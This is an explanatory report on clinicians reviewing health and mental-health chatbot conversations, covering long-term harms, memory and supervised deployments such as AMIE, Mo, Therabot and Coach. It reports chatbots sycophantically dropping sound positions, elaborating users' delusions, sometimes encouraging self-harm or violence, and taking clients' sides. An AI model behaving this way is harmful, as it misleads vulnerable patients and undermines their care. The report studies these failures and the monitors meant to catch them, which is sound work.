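The design of these tests makes the last page look like a better choice for a reviewer with little time than it is. The simulated user kept up the pressure until the final message, and in the tests with 20 and 25 turns the conversation stopped at the first failure. A real patient may get the chatbot's endorsement and then change the subject. If the chatbot recovers, the last page will look reassuring even though the patient has already read its worst replies.

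Someone who reads the last page also needs to know what the chatbot said earlier, because the last page shows its final position but not any it abandoned. In about 70% of the failing conversations in FIGS, the model gave up a sound position without a good reason. A clinician would read the fifth reply to the woman on sertraline very differently after learning that the first said only that tiredness is a known side effect.

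An excerpt can reveal a definite error, such as a guarantee that nothing bad will happen. But one from the middle of the sertraline conversation would show sympathy and a fair remark about short appointments. Excerpts can also hide agreement that a chatbot expresses only through its advice. In one of the stereotype conversations, a model told a traveller that they didn't have to believe everyone in a country was out to get them, but should act as if it were true. The judge did not count this as a collapse, because the model had not said the stereotype was true. A clinician who checks each reply for false statements might approve this one for the same reason.

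An accurate summary of the evening's conversation about sertraline might include that the patient reported tiredness, suspected her medication and felt better after missing some tablets, and that the chatbot offered support and suggested telling her doctor. The psychologist would learn about the missed doses, but not that the chatbot had examined only one explanation. A more useful summary would list the chatbot's first and last positions on each health question, and any new facts that came up in between.

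A language model that writes the summary may also adopt the patient's framing, though there is some evidence that a separate model can resist it. Zuo and colleagues gave transcripts of finished consultations with biased patients to o1-mini, a reasoning model, and had it choose the diagnosis. For most of the chatbots tested, accuracy was about 10 to 39 points higher than when the chatbot chose the diagnosis itself. The transcripts therefore still contained much of the information needed for a correct answer. But o1-mini may have been better at diagnosis, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to using a separate model.

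Of these formats, only the full transcript reliably lets a clinician compare the beginning of a conversation with the end. But a clinician who reads it in order follows the same small steps as the patient, so each reply may seem reasonable after the one before. Nobody has tested whether this misleads clinicians. A reviewer could guard against it by reading the chatbot's first and last answers to a question before looking for why the answer changed. The change is not a fault if the patient supplied good evidence. In FIGS, every model changed its position whenever the evidence warranted it.

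In the sertraline conversation, the chatbot first describes a possible side effect and later treats it as an established cause, though the only new evidence is one good weekend. Comparing the two replies takes a minute once the psychologist has found them, but they may be half an hour of chat apart. If the chatbot keeps memories between sessions, the first reply may be in a transcript from another night.

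## Harms that appear only across many sessions

Some harms don't show even in a complete transcript of one evening, because they are changes over weeks or months. If the woman on sertraline keeps writing to the chatbot every night, she may come to depend on it, see less of her friends and lose faith in her psychologist, even though a careful reviewer might approve every conversation.

### What would reveal each harm

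Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-term effects of chatbots into four groups. Socio-affective effects concern attachment and relationships, while cognitive effects concern lost skills and misplaced trust. Epistemic effects are changes in beliefs and goals, including delusions that a chatbot reinforces. Clinical effects are new or worsening mental health problems and compulsive use. A clinician would add two harms to this list: patients may lose trust in the person treating them, and they may delay or drop care.

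| Harm | What one session may show | What would reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Growing dependence | A patient chats after a bad day and feels better | Use keeps rising, the patient is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, and attempts to cut down fail |
| Withdrawal from other people | Advice about an awkward dinner with friends | The patient meets and calls fewer people than some months earlier |
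| A delusion elaborated over weeks | Curiosity about physics or machine consciousness | The belief grows more certain, contrary evidence stops mattering, and the patient acts on it |
| Reassurance that maintains anxiety | A correct answer that a headache is probably harmless | The same question returns at shorter and shorter intervals |
| Loss of trust in the clinician | Sympathy about a rushed appointment | The patient tells the clinician less, or rates their working relationship lower than before |
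| Delayed or dropped care | Sensible advice on self-care | Missed appointments, uncollected prescriptions, or an illness that a doctor finds late |

Good replies can add up to harm, and reassurance is the clearest example. Suppose a man asks whether his headaches could mean a brain tumour. The chatbot correctly answers that tension and poor sleep are much more likely causes, and lists the symptoms that would need a doctor. He feels better for three days and then asks again. By the second month he asks every night, because the relief he gets from each answer reinforces the habit of asking. Therapists who treat health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder try to reduce reassurance-seeking for this reason. A doctor who read all of the chatbot's answers might find nothing to correct, and would see the problem only by checking how often the man asked.

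A delusion can begin in sessions about something harmless. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. A reviewer who opened one of the first sessions would have seen someone writing a story.

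Patients who withdraw from friends or stop seeking care may leave no sign of it in the transcript. People rarely tell a chatbot that they did not phone a friend. A patient who decides, after a comforting answer, that she doesn't need a doctor can close the app, and the only sign is that the clinic has no appointment for her. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a user who never mentions a psychological problem may still have one. A reviewer also cannot tell whether a patient who stops writing has recovered, switched to another chatbot or become too ill to write.

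### Why most tests cover a single session

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews which found that tests of one reply or one session dominate research on AI in mental health care. One reason is a shortage of long conversation histories. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that the average interaction in WildChat, a widely used public collection of real chatbot conversations, is only 2.5 turns per user. The companies that run chatbots hold most of the long histories and seldom share them.

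Mitchell and colleagues explain why researchers can't easily make up the shortage. In a controlled trial, people drop out, behave differently because they know someone is logging their conversations, and usually take part for only a few weeks. Studies of natural use can cover years, but they can't separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that happened to the user. Simulating users puts no one at risk, but the simulated users behave less realistically as the simulation goes on.

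Standard training methods have the same limitation, because they don't penalize a reply if the people who preferred it later regret the advice. A model can therefore do well in training and testing without anyone having checked how months of its replies affect a person.

### Two trials of repeated use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

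Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and less sociable, with higher scores for dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not assign how much time each participant spent with the chatbot. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might both chat more and feel lonelier in the fourth, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for the breakup.

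The differences between the assigned groups were small. With time held constant, the engaging voice lowered dependence by 0.11 points on a five-point scale compared with text, and personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a four-point scale compared with open-ended ones. Adjusting for time can bias these comparisons, because the type of chatbot itself affected how long people talked. They spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text.

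Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Use was also light, averaging 5.32 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, below the half-hour that the woman on sertraline spends. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbot use helps or harms patients like her.

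Other researchers have varied how much the chatbot agrees with people. In 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science*. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, cite that paper as evidence that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Mitchell and colleagues also cite it as evidence of increased emotional dependence. The effects of one conversation suggest how a harm might begin, but they can't show whether it grows over repeated conversations.

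Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions over three weeks and discussed situations where validation could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group's preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's. People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). This difference of 0.20 standard deviations means that a random member of the sycophantic group had about a 56% chance of being less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group. A psychologist could not recognise such an effect in one patient, but it could matter across millions of users.

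The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the trial did not find withdrawal. The change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted, rather than building up week by week. Of the measures taken after every session, only participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them rose over time, and it rose in the neutral group too. Three weeks may be too short to see more.

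Both main differences are between a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one. People without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so the trial shows little about how using any chatbot compares with using none.

A separate experiment suggests that patients won't usually complain about sycophancy, so a clinic can't rely on complaints to detect it. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot as the one they most wanted to keep using. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

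### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Severe delusions are unlikely to appear in trials that follow healthy volunteers for a few weeks. Moore and colleagues instead collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per person. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

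The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a Gemini model label each message for them, using the previous three messages as context. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It often rephrased what the user had said, called it unique and extended it into something grander. Most of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic in some way, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

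Some of this would be easy for a reviewer to catch. At a rate of 15.5%, 20 user messages picked at random from all the logs would include at least one delusional message about 97% of the time (1 − 0.845^20). The chatbot's worst replies were also recognisable one at a time. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, it encouraged the user in a third of cases, according to the paper's main figures. (One passage gives 17%, which is the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

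But a reviewer would want to find the problem earlier, when the user was still asking about physics. The logs are less useful for this because the percentages average over months of messages, including those sent after the delusion took hold. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and express more affection.

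The logs also can't show how common such spirals are or what caused them. The participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study had no medical diagnoses and no logs from people who had used chatbots just as heavily without harm. If chatbots flatter those people equally often, flattery alone doesn't explain who becomes deluded. The labels are also approximate, because agreement between the model's labels and those of human raters was only moderate. Most conversations with an identified model were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, but Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5.

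### What memory carries from one session to the next

Many chatbots now remember things about their users. According to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), software usually extracts short snippets of text from a conversation and stores them. In later sessions, it retrieves the snippets that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The paper's tests of three popular memory systems suggest that these systems may increase sycophancy.

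For the woman on sertraline, a snippet might read "sertraline makes her tired". She was only guessing when she said this one evening, but the snippet leaves out her doubt, and the chatbot may treat it as background in every later session. A psychologist who reads a later transcript will not see where the assumption came from unless the log includes the retrieved snippets.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of memory using real chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot an average of about 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from posts on a Reddit forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

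Each model answered without any history, with the student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the user distilled from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
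| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the models, the short profiles had a larger effect than the full conversations, which is odd if the effect comes from what the model knows about the user. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the memories. Some models also became more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. GPT 5.1's result shows that memory does not always make a model more agreeable. These models are about a year old or more, so a clinic would need to test its own chatbot with and without memory.

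The experiment measured replies to standard dilemmas, not what happened to the students, so it shows one way sycophancy could increase across sessions but not that anyone was harmed. Turning memory off may not prevent that increase, because users can carry the context over themselves. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot to write a passage that would preserve its personality, then pasted the passage into new conversations.

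### Good advice at the wrong time

Memory could also help a chatbot support someone through a long recovery, and Min and colleagues tested whether it does. They started from chatbot histories donated by 22 people, with a median of 364 sessions per person, and built simulated users who shared those people's circumstances and writing style. For 60 sessions, a small language model played the users and another model, equipped with a memory system, played the assistant. Halfway through, the simulated user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The user later brought the crisis up again in some versions but not in others.

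The researchers worked with three mental health professionals to divide recovery into stages and specify what advice suits each. For example, someone in immediate danger needs help to get through the night, while someone who has calmed down and wants to plan ahead is ready for a safety plan or a therapist. Advice is premature if it suits a later stage than the person has reached, such as a long-term self-improvement routine for someone still shaken by the crisis. It lags if it suits an earlier stage, such as when the chatbot keeps suggesting breathing exercises to someone who is ready to move on.

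In sessions where users had a crisis or returned to one, 7.4% of the chatbot's advice after that point was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. Premature advice was more common when users brought up the crisis again but were making no progress (18.4%) than when they were recovering steadily (10.1%). A reviewer who reads only one session may see a sensible recommendation to find a therapist without knowing that the patient shut down the last time the chatbot pressed for it.

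Missing support was much more common than bad advice. Only 1.8% of sessions contained anything the clinicians considered unproductive. But when users did not bring up the crisis again, the assistant left out expected support in 59.3% of sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61.4% for self-harm and 82.7% for anxiety. It most often failed to follow up and to plan next steps. When users brought up the crisis themselves, the rates fell to 30.8%, 38.3% and 66.8%.

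A clinician could easily miss a chatbot's failure to check in after a crisis. If a patient writes about suicide and four days later the chatbot helps her with a recipe, the second transcript looks harmless, and only someone who knows about the earlier session will notice that the chatbot never asked how she was. Some of these omissions may be defensible, though. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a check-in could lower the risk of relapse or be an unwelcome reminder, and a user who never mentions a crisis again may not want to discuss it.

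The simulations used one assistant model and scripted crises, and language models labelled the results. Human reviewers found the simulated messages as true to the simulated user's profile as real messages from the person that user was based on (87.9% and 88.0%). This is evidence that the writing was realistic, but not that the recoveries were, because the researchers had decided how those would unfold. No real person took part in the crises, so the study measures how often this assistant mistimed or omitted support, but not whether anyone would have been worse off as a result.

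### What it would take to show cause

Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but note that the direction of the link is unclear. As with the Danish psychiatric records, distress may cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it.

Many people also report benefits. Min and colleagues cite users who described chatbots as nearly lifesaving, and studies in which loneliness, anxiety, depression and symptoms of eating disorders fell within weeks. They add that few studies followed people afterwards, and that the improvements shrank or disappeared in those that did. Nightly chats could make one patient less lonely and another more dependent, so an average across patients could hide both effects.

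People randomly assigned to a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people assigned to a neutral one, and slightly more inclined to treat the chatbot as they would a friend. Neither change amounts to clinical dependence, which remains plausible because heavier users score higher on measures of it. The evidence that chatbot use leads people to withdraw from others is also only correlational, and the three-week trial found no sign of withdrawal. The logs show that chatbots have helped people elaborate delusions over many sessions, but not that those people would have stayed well without the chatbots.

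None of these longitudinal studies measured whether reassurance kept patients anxious, whether patients lost trust in their clinicians, or whether they stopped getting care, though all three harms are plausible. Some people in the Polish survey had cancelled a medical visit because of an AI's answer, but nobody checked whether they were right to cancel.

A trial of reassurance would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign anxious patients to a chatbot that answers every repeated question, or to one that answers once and then helps them tolerate the uncertainty. If reassurance maintains anxiety, patients with the first chatbot should feel calmer on the night they ask, but be more anxious and ask more often after two or three months. In a trial of dependence, the comparison group should be similar patients whom the researchers help to use their chatbot less. Researchers would have to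 compare the groups as assigned, regardless of how much each patient chatted, and measure outcomes outside the chat. For trust and dropped care, those outcomes would include attendance at appointments, prescriptions collected, and a doctor's judgement of whether the missed care was necessary.

Delusions are too rare to study in a trial. Suppose one person in 1,000 develops a delusion each year without a chatbot, and two in 1,000 do with one. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. It would also be unethical to give people at risk of psychosis a chatbot that researchers expected to harm them.

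Researchers could instead start with people who have recently developed delusions and compare their earlier chat logs with those of similar people who have not. They would have to use only messages from before the first symptoms, because heavy chatbot use can be a symptom. The comparison group would also need to include people who had raised equally strange ideas. If chatbots had endorsed those ideas more often for the people who later became ill, that would be much stronger evidence that chatbots contribute to delusions than any number of logs from harmed users alone.

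## What supervised chatbots in real use have shown

Some chatbots already talk to real patients under supervision, and the organisations that run them have begun to publish what their reviewers found. The arrangements differ in who reviews, what they see, when they see it and what they can do about it:

| Chatbot and its use | Who reviews | What they see | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
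| AMIE, interviews before a clinic visit | A physician | The whole chat | As it happens | Stop the chat, correct errors afterwards |
| Mo, general medical questions | A general practitioner | Every reply | Within 15 minutes of sending | Hide the reply and take over |
| Therabot, therapy in a clinical trial | Trained research staff | Every reply | After sending | Contact the participant |
| Coach, support between therapy sessions | Software, the client's therapist and company clinicians | Software scores every chat, therapists can open most, company clinicians read a subset | Software during the chat, people afterwards | Pause the chat, switch the chatbot off, change how it works |
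| ChatGPT with Trusted Contact | OpenAI staff | Cases that software flags for self-harm | Ideally within an hour | Notify a person the user has chosen |

### A physician watching every conversation

AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, had the closest supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its first test with real patients, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms and then, unlike g-AMIE, told them the possible diagnoses.

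A physician watched each chat live through a video call with a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to stop a chat if someone was in immediate danger, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards they talked to the patient and corrected any errors they had noticed.

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such chats could need stopping. The researchers switched AMIE to a faster underlying model after 50 chats, so the limit for either version alone is about 6%.

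The physicians spoke up in three cases, but only one involved a definite mistake by the chatbot, which had described a past operation as upcoming. In another, the physician asked more about the patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in the third, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A search for false statements would have found only the first case.

Nobody measured what the supervising physicians missed. Other physicians later rated the transcripts, with three rating each case, and gave unfavourable marks for the patient's medical history in two cases, family history in four and medication history in one. These gaps did not meet the criteria for stopping a chat, so they don't count as failures of supervision. They do show that a chat can pass live supervision and still leave out information a doctor would want.

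The clinicians who then saw the patients were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. They completed surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who attended, and in 16 of those surveys (27%) they said they had not had a chance to review either document. The surveys therefore confirm a review for only 44 of the 98 patients. Research staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so better software might solve much of this problem. In 57% of the cases where clinicians had reviewed the material, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. That may mean better care, but some supervisors worried that clinicians would settle on the chatbot's diagnosis too early.

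The setting was also safer than ordinary use. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people whose main complaint was about mental health, and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Patients knew a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from arguing with the chatbot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

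### Checking replies after the patient has read them

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a service that lets members message a doctor. In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) report on three weeks in which the company offered some of these members a chatbot called Mo. A general practitioner had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes of its being sent. The doctor could stop the chatbot at any point, or hide a bad message and take over the conversation. When Mo had finished, the doctor had to review the whole exchange and write to the patient.

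Mo sent 1,265 messages. Doctors rated 45 of them (3.6%) as poor and hid another three, which the company reports caused no harm. Overall, they judged 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent and none dangerous. They did find potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation.

A typical conversation with Mo could end before the fifteen-minute deadline for the doctor's first rating. Mo typically replied within seconds and patients in just over a minute, so a conversation with about four messages from Mo could be over in six minutes. Lizée and colleagues do not report how quickly the doctors responded. The deadline does limit how long a patient can rely on bad advice, and the doctor can correct that advice in the compulsory message at the end.

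The doctors who supervised the conversations also rated them, with no second reader, so the study does not estimate how many errors they missed. People also handled the hardest conversations. Mo classed 41% of the conversations during its hours of operation as out of scope, some because they concerned insurance and others because the patient showed signs of mental distress. Five of the six authors work for Alan and receive stock options.

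Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot that offered therapy to adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the researchers randomly assigned 106 people to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. Trained staff checked every reply after Therabot sent it, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate.

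Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it had given medical advice. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that 95% of the participants with access used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each. That is about 26,000 messages in total, so if Therabot replied once to each, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

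That rate is far below the 3.6% of Mo's messages that doctors rated as poor, but the two figures don't show that Therabot was safer, because the number of interventions depends on what reviewers consider worth acting on. Clicking on "poor" takes a second, while contacting a participant takes longer and may alarm them, so the Dartmouth staff probably let minor faults pass.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average symptom reduction of 51% for participants with depression. People on the waiting list also improved, with depression scores falling by 2.6 points over the first four weeks, compared with 6.1 points for people using Therabot, on a scale from 0 to 27. The difference is large enough to matter, but it reflects the combined effect of Therabot and its supervisors. No group used the chatbot without supervision, so the trial cannot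 show whether the 28 interventions prevented harm or whether the chatbot would have done as well alone.

About 27% of the trial's participants were receiving other treatment, so for most of them only the research staff were in a position to notice a problem. According to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Dartmouth's Therabot was still available only in approved research studies in August 2026.

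### Grow Therapy's three layers

Reading every reply is much harder when a chatbot has tens of thousands of users. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects clients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, offers a chatbot, Coach, for use between appointments. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over ten months. They call this "human on the loop" and cite the research on vigilance to defend it.

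The first layer is design. Psychologists wrote the instructions for Coach, which is meant to help clients reflect and practise skills from therapy. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, guide people through trauma or handle a crisis, and should refer clients to their therapist for these. Before release, the company tests each version on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more of a drug than their doctor prescribed.

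The second layer works during the conversation. Each client message goes to two language models at once. One writes the reply, and the other checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If the second model finds a moderate concern, Coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of help. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line's number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

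This safety model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, not the quality of Coach's replies. Nothing in the second layer is designed to interrupt when a calm client receives a flattering reply that encourages a bad decision.

The third layer is meant to find such replies afterwards. Another language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset, prioritizing safety events and reading a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations than of others. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison.

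Choosing more long conversations for review is sensible because, in simulations, sycophancy tends to appear late in a conversation. The random sample is even more valuable because without it reviewers would never learn about problems the software misses.

Therapists provide a further check. According to Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, they can read summaries and full messages by default, but clients can switch to a private mode in which the therapist receives only messages the system identifies as a possible safety concern. If the woman on sertraline used Coach in private mode, her therapist would see a remark about skipped doses only if the software considered it a safety matter. Private mode may still be worth having, because a client who could not hide anything from her therapist might take her most sensitive questions to another chatbot, where the therapist would see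 nothing.

Therapists also see an alert only when they check their Grow Therapy online dashboard, and nobody at the company watches conversations live. If the software pauses a client's chat on Friday evening, she may lose the chatbot for the weekend, even if she was never in danger. Scult and colleagues do not report how quickly therapists respond or how often they restore access.

### Two faults that reviewers found

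Grow Therapy's clinicians noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending some people with symptoms of panic to crisis resources. A client who describes a racing heart and a feeling of dread may need help getting through a panic attack, but the software interrupted the conversation and suggested a suicide and crisis line. The company adjusted the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report fewer unnecessary interruptions with no loss in the detection of real danger.

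They give no figures for either claim. The first is easier to believe because needless interruptions were apparently common enough for reviewers to notice a pattern. Real emergencies are rarer, so it takes many more conversations to show that a higher threshold has not caused the software to miss any. If the company tested the new threshold on 30 real emergencies and the software caught them all, it could still be missing up to about 10% of emergencies.

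The second fault was sycophancy. When clients complained about other people, Coach tended to accept and reinforce their account without helping them consider their own part in the conflict. Scult and colleagues illustrate this with a mock conversation about a friend with bipolar disorder. The chatbot sympathises, calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests keeping a distance, and finally assures the client that "protecting yourself is the right call", without asking for the friend's side of the story.

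The company traced part of the problem to the chatbot's memory window, which is how much of the earlier conversation the model takes into account when it writes a reply. As a client's version of events filled more of that window, Coach increasingly adopted the client's emotional stance. The company shortened the window, and Scult and colleagues report that later evaluation found a measurable improvement in the sycophancy score, but they do not give its size.

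This is the best example so far of clinician review catching a gradual fault in a chatbot that real patients use. Reviewers who read whole conversations saw the same pattern of sycophancy with different clients, which the safety model did not screen for. Engineers could then correct it for everyone.

Coach's tendency to take clients' sides was probably easier to find than most slow harms, because it was part of how the chatbot worked and could recur with any client who complained about someone. Reviewers did not need to follow one person for months to notice it. Scult and colleagues describe no case in which they noticed one client becoming isolated or gradually more deluded. They also do not report how long the problem had existed before anyone noticed, or whether the company told the clients who had received one-sided advice.

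Shortening a chatbot's memory so that it retains less of a client's complaints can also make it forget other things about the person, possibly including a recent crisis. In the simulations by Min and colleagues, the assistant often failed to follow up after a crisis even with a memory system. Grow Therapy would need to check whether its change made such omissions more common, and whether a less agreeable Coach is also colder.

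### How much the automatic flags capture

Scult and colleagues report that reviewers judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. They conclude that the flags catch a substantial proportion of quality concerns. Whether they are right depends on how many conversations the software flags, which they do not report.

Suppose the software flags a share f of all conversations, and reviewers would rate a share q of the unflagged ones as poor. They would then rate 4q of the flagged ones as poor, and the share of all poor conversations that the software flags is

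4qf / (4qf + q(1 − f)) = 4f / (1 + 3f)

The unknown rate q cancels out. These are the results for several hypothetical flag rates, with the time it would take to read every flagged conversation at ten minutes each:

| Hypothetical share flagged | Share of poor conversations flagged | Reading time over ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 2,900 hours |
| 10% | 31% | 5,900 hours |
| 20% | 50% | 11,800 hours |
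| 50% | 80% | 29,400 hours |

At a 5% flag rate, reviewers who read every flagged conversation would miss 83% of the poor ones. They would still find over three times as many as by reading the same number at random, so the flags save effort. But even when flagged conversations are four times as likely to be poor as unflagged ones, the software can miss most of what a clinician would object to.

The ratio also doesn't show how common poor conversations are. It would be the same if reviewers had rated 4% of flagged conversations and 1% of unflagged ones as poor, or 80% and 20%. The service would be good in the first case, although most of its flags would be false. In the second case most flags would be correct, but the service would be bad because at least a fifth of its conversations would be poor.

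The factor of four is uncertain. Scult and colleagues do not give the number of conversations behind it, how often two reviewers agreed, or whether reviewers could see the automatic score before giving their own. Reviewers who knew that the software had given a conversation a low score may have looked harder for faults, which would inflate the ratio.

Whether a conversation is flagged also depends on which scores trigger a flag. The automatic evaluator rated the mock conversation about the friend as unacceptable for sycophancy, effectiveness and respect for the chatbot's role, but rated its overall quality as acceptable and its empathy as good. A rule based on the overall rating would not have flagged it.

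Reviewers were less likely to rate a low-scoring conversation as problematic if the safety model had also intervened. Scult and colleagues suggest that the intervention had often already improved the conversation. That may be right, but the chatbot also has fewer chances to do badly when a conversation is paused, and reviewers may be lenient when they can see that a safeguard has worked.

The company has published one figure that resembles sensitivity. In its launch announcement, Grow Therapy (2026) stated that the safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns in the conversations that its clinicians had reviewed. The way reviewers choose conversations could easily produce such a figure even if the system missed many concerns. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain a concern, and the system flags 700 of them. Reviewers read all 700 but only 2% of the unflagged conversations,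 so they find about six of the 300 that the system missed. They would know of 706 concerns, of which the system had flagged 99%, although its true sensitivity was 70%. To correct this, the company would have to count each of the six as 50. It may have done so, but it did not explain the calculation in the announcement.

### Whether clients are better off

Clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations and showed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. Both figures come from a language model's analysis of the text. A client who hears that her friend is entirely to blame may sound more hopeful, so the sycophancy that reviewers objected to could have raised these scores. Scult and colleagues report no symptom scores, hospital admissions or other client outcomes.

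In the company white paper *Responsible AI in mental health*, Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026) describe their data more cautiously as "early signals, not clinical proof". They report that nearly 80,000 clients had used Coach within five months. If the 352,649 conversations came from at least that many people, the average client had no more than four or five conversations. Some clients may write every night, but most of the data come from occasional use, so they are of little help in judging what happens over a hundred sessions.

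Grow Therapy also tries to keep some high-risk clients away from Coach. Its *Provider Resource Hub* advises therapists that Coach may be unsuitable for people with active psychosis, a severe crisis, poor insight or certain severe personality disorders. The company does not offer Coach to minors, or in Illinois, where the law restricts AI in therapy. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean that Coach's record cannot show how well the same supervision would work for the people most likely to develop delusions.

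All five people who wrote the report on Coach have ties to the company. Three are employees, one is an adviser, and one is working with the company on other research. These ties don't make the report false, and it discloses two unflattering faults. But people with an interest in the product chose which figures to publish, and the report does not include those that would show how often supervision fails.

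### An audit that tried to count the misses

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, has published more of the kinds of figures that Grow Therapy left out. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 randomly selected conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Four of the six authors work for the company.

An LLM judge screened the conversations and flagged 800 that might involve either risk. Ash's own safety classifier had already detected 456 of these, so clinicians read the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and in 77 of those the chatbot had offered crisis resources even though the classifier had missed the risk. In the other three, clients wrote about self-harm and received no crisis resources. One had used the ambiguous abbreviation "SH", and another had promised to contact a person.

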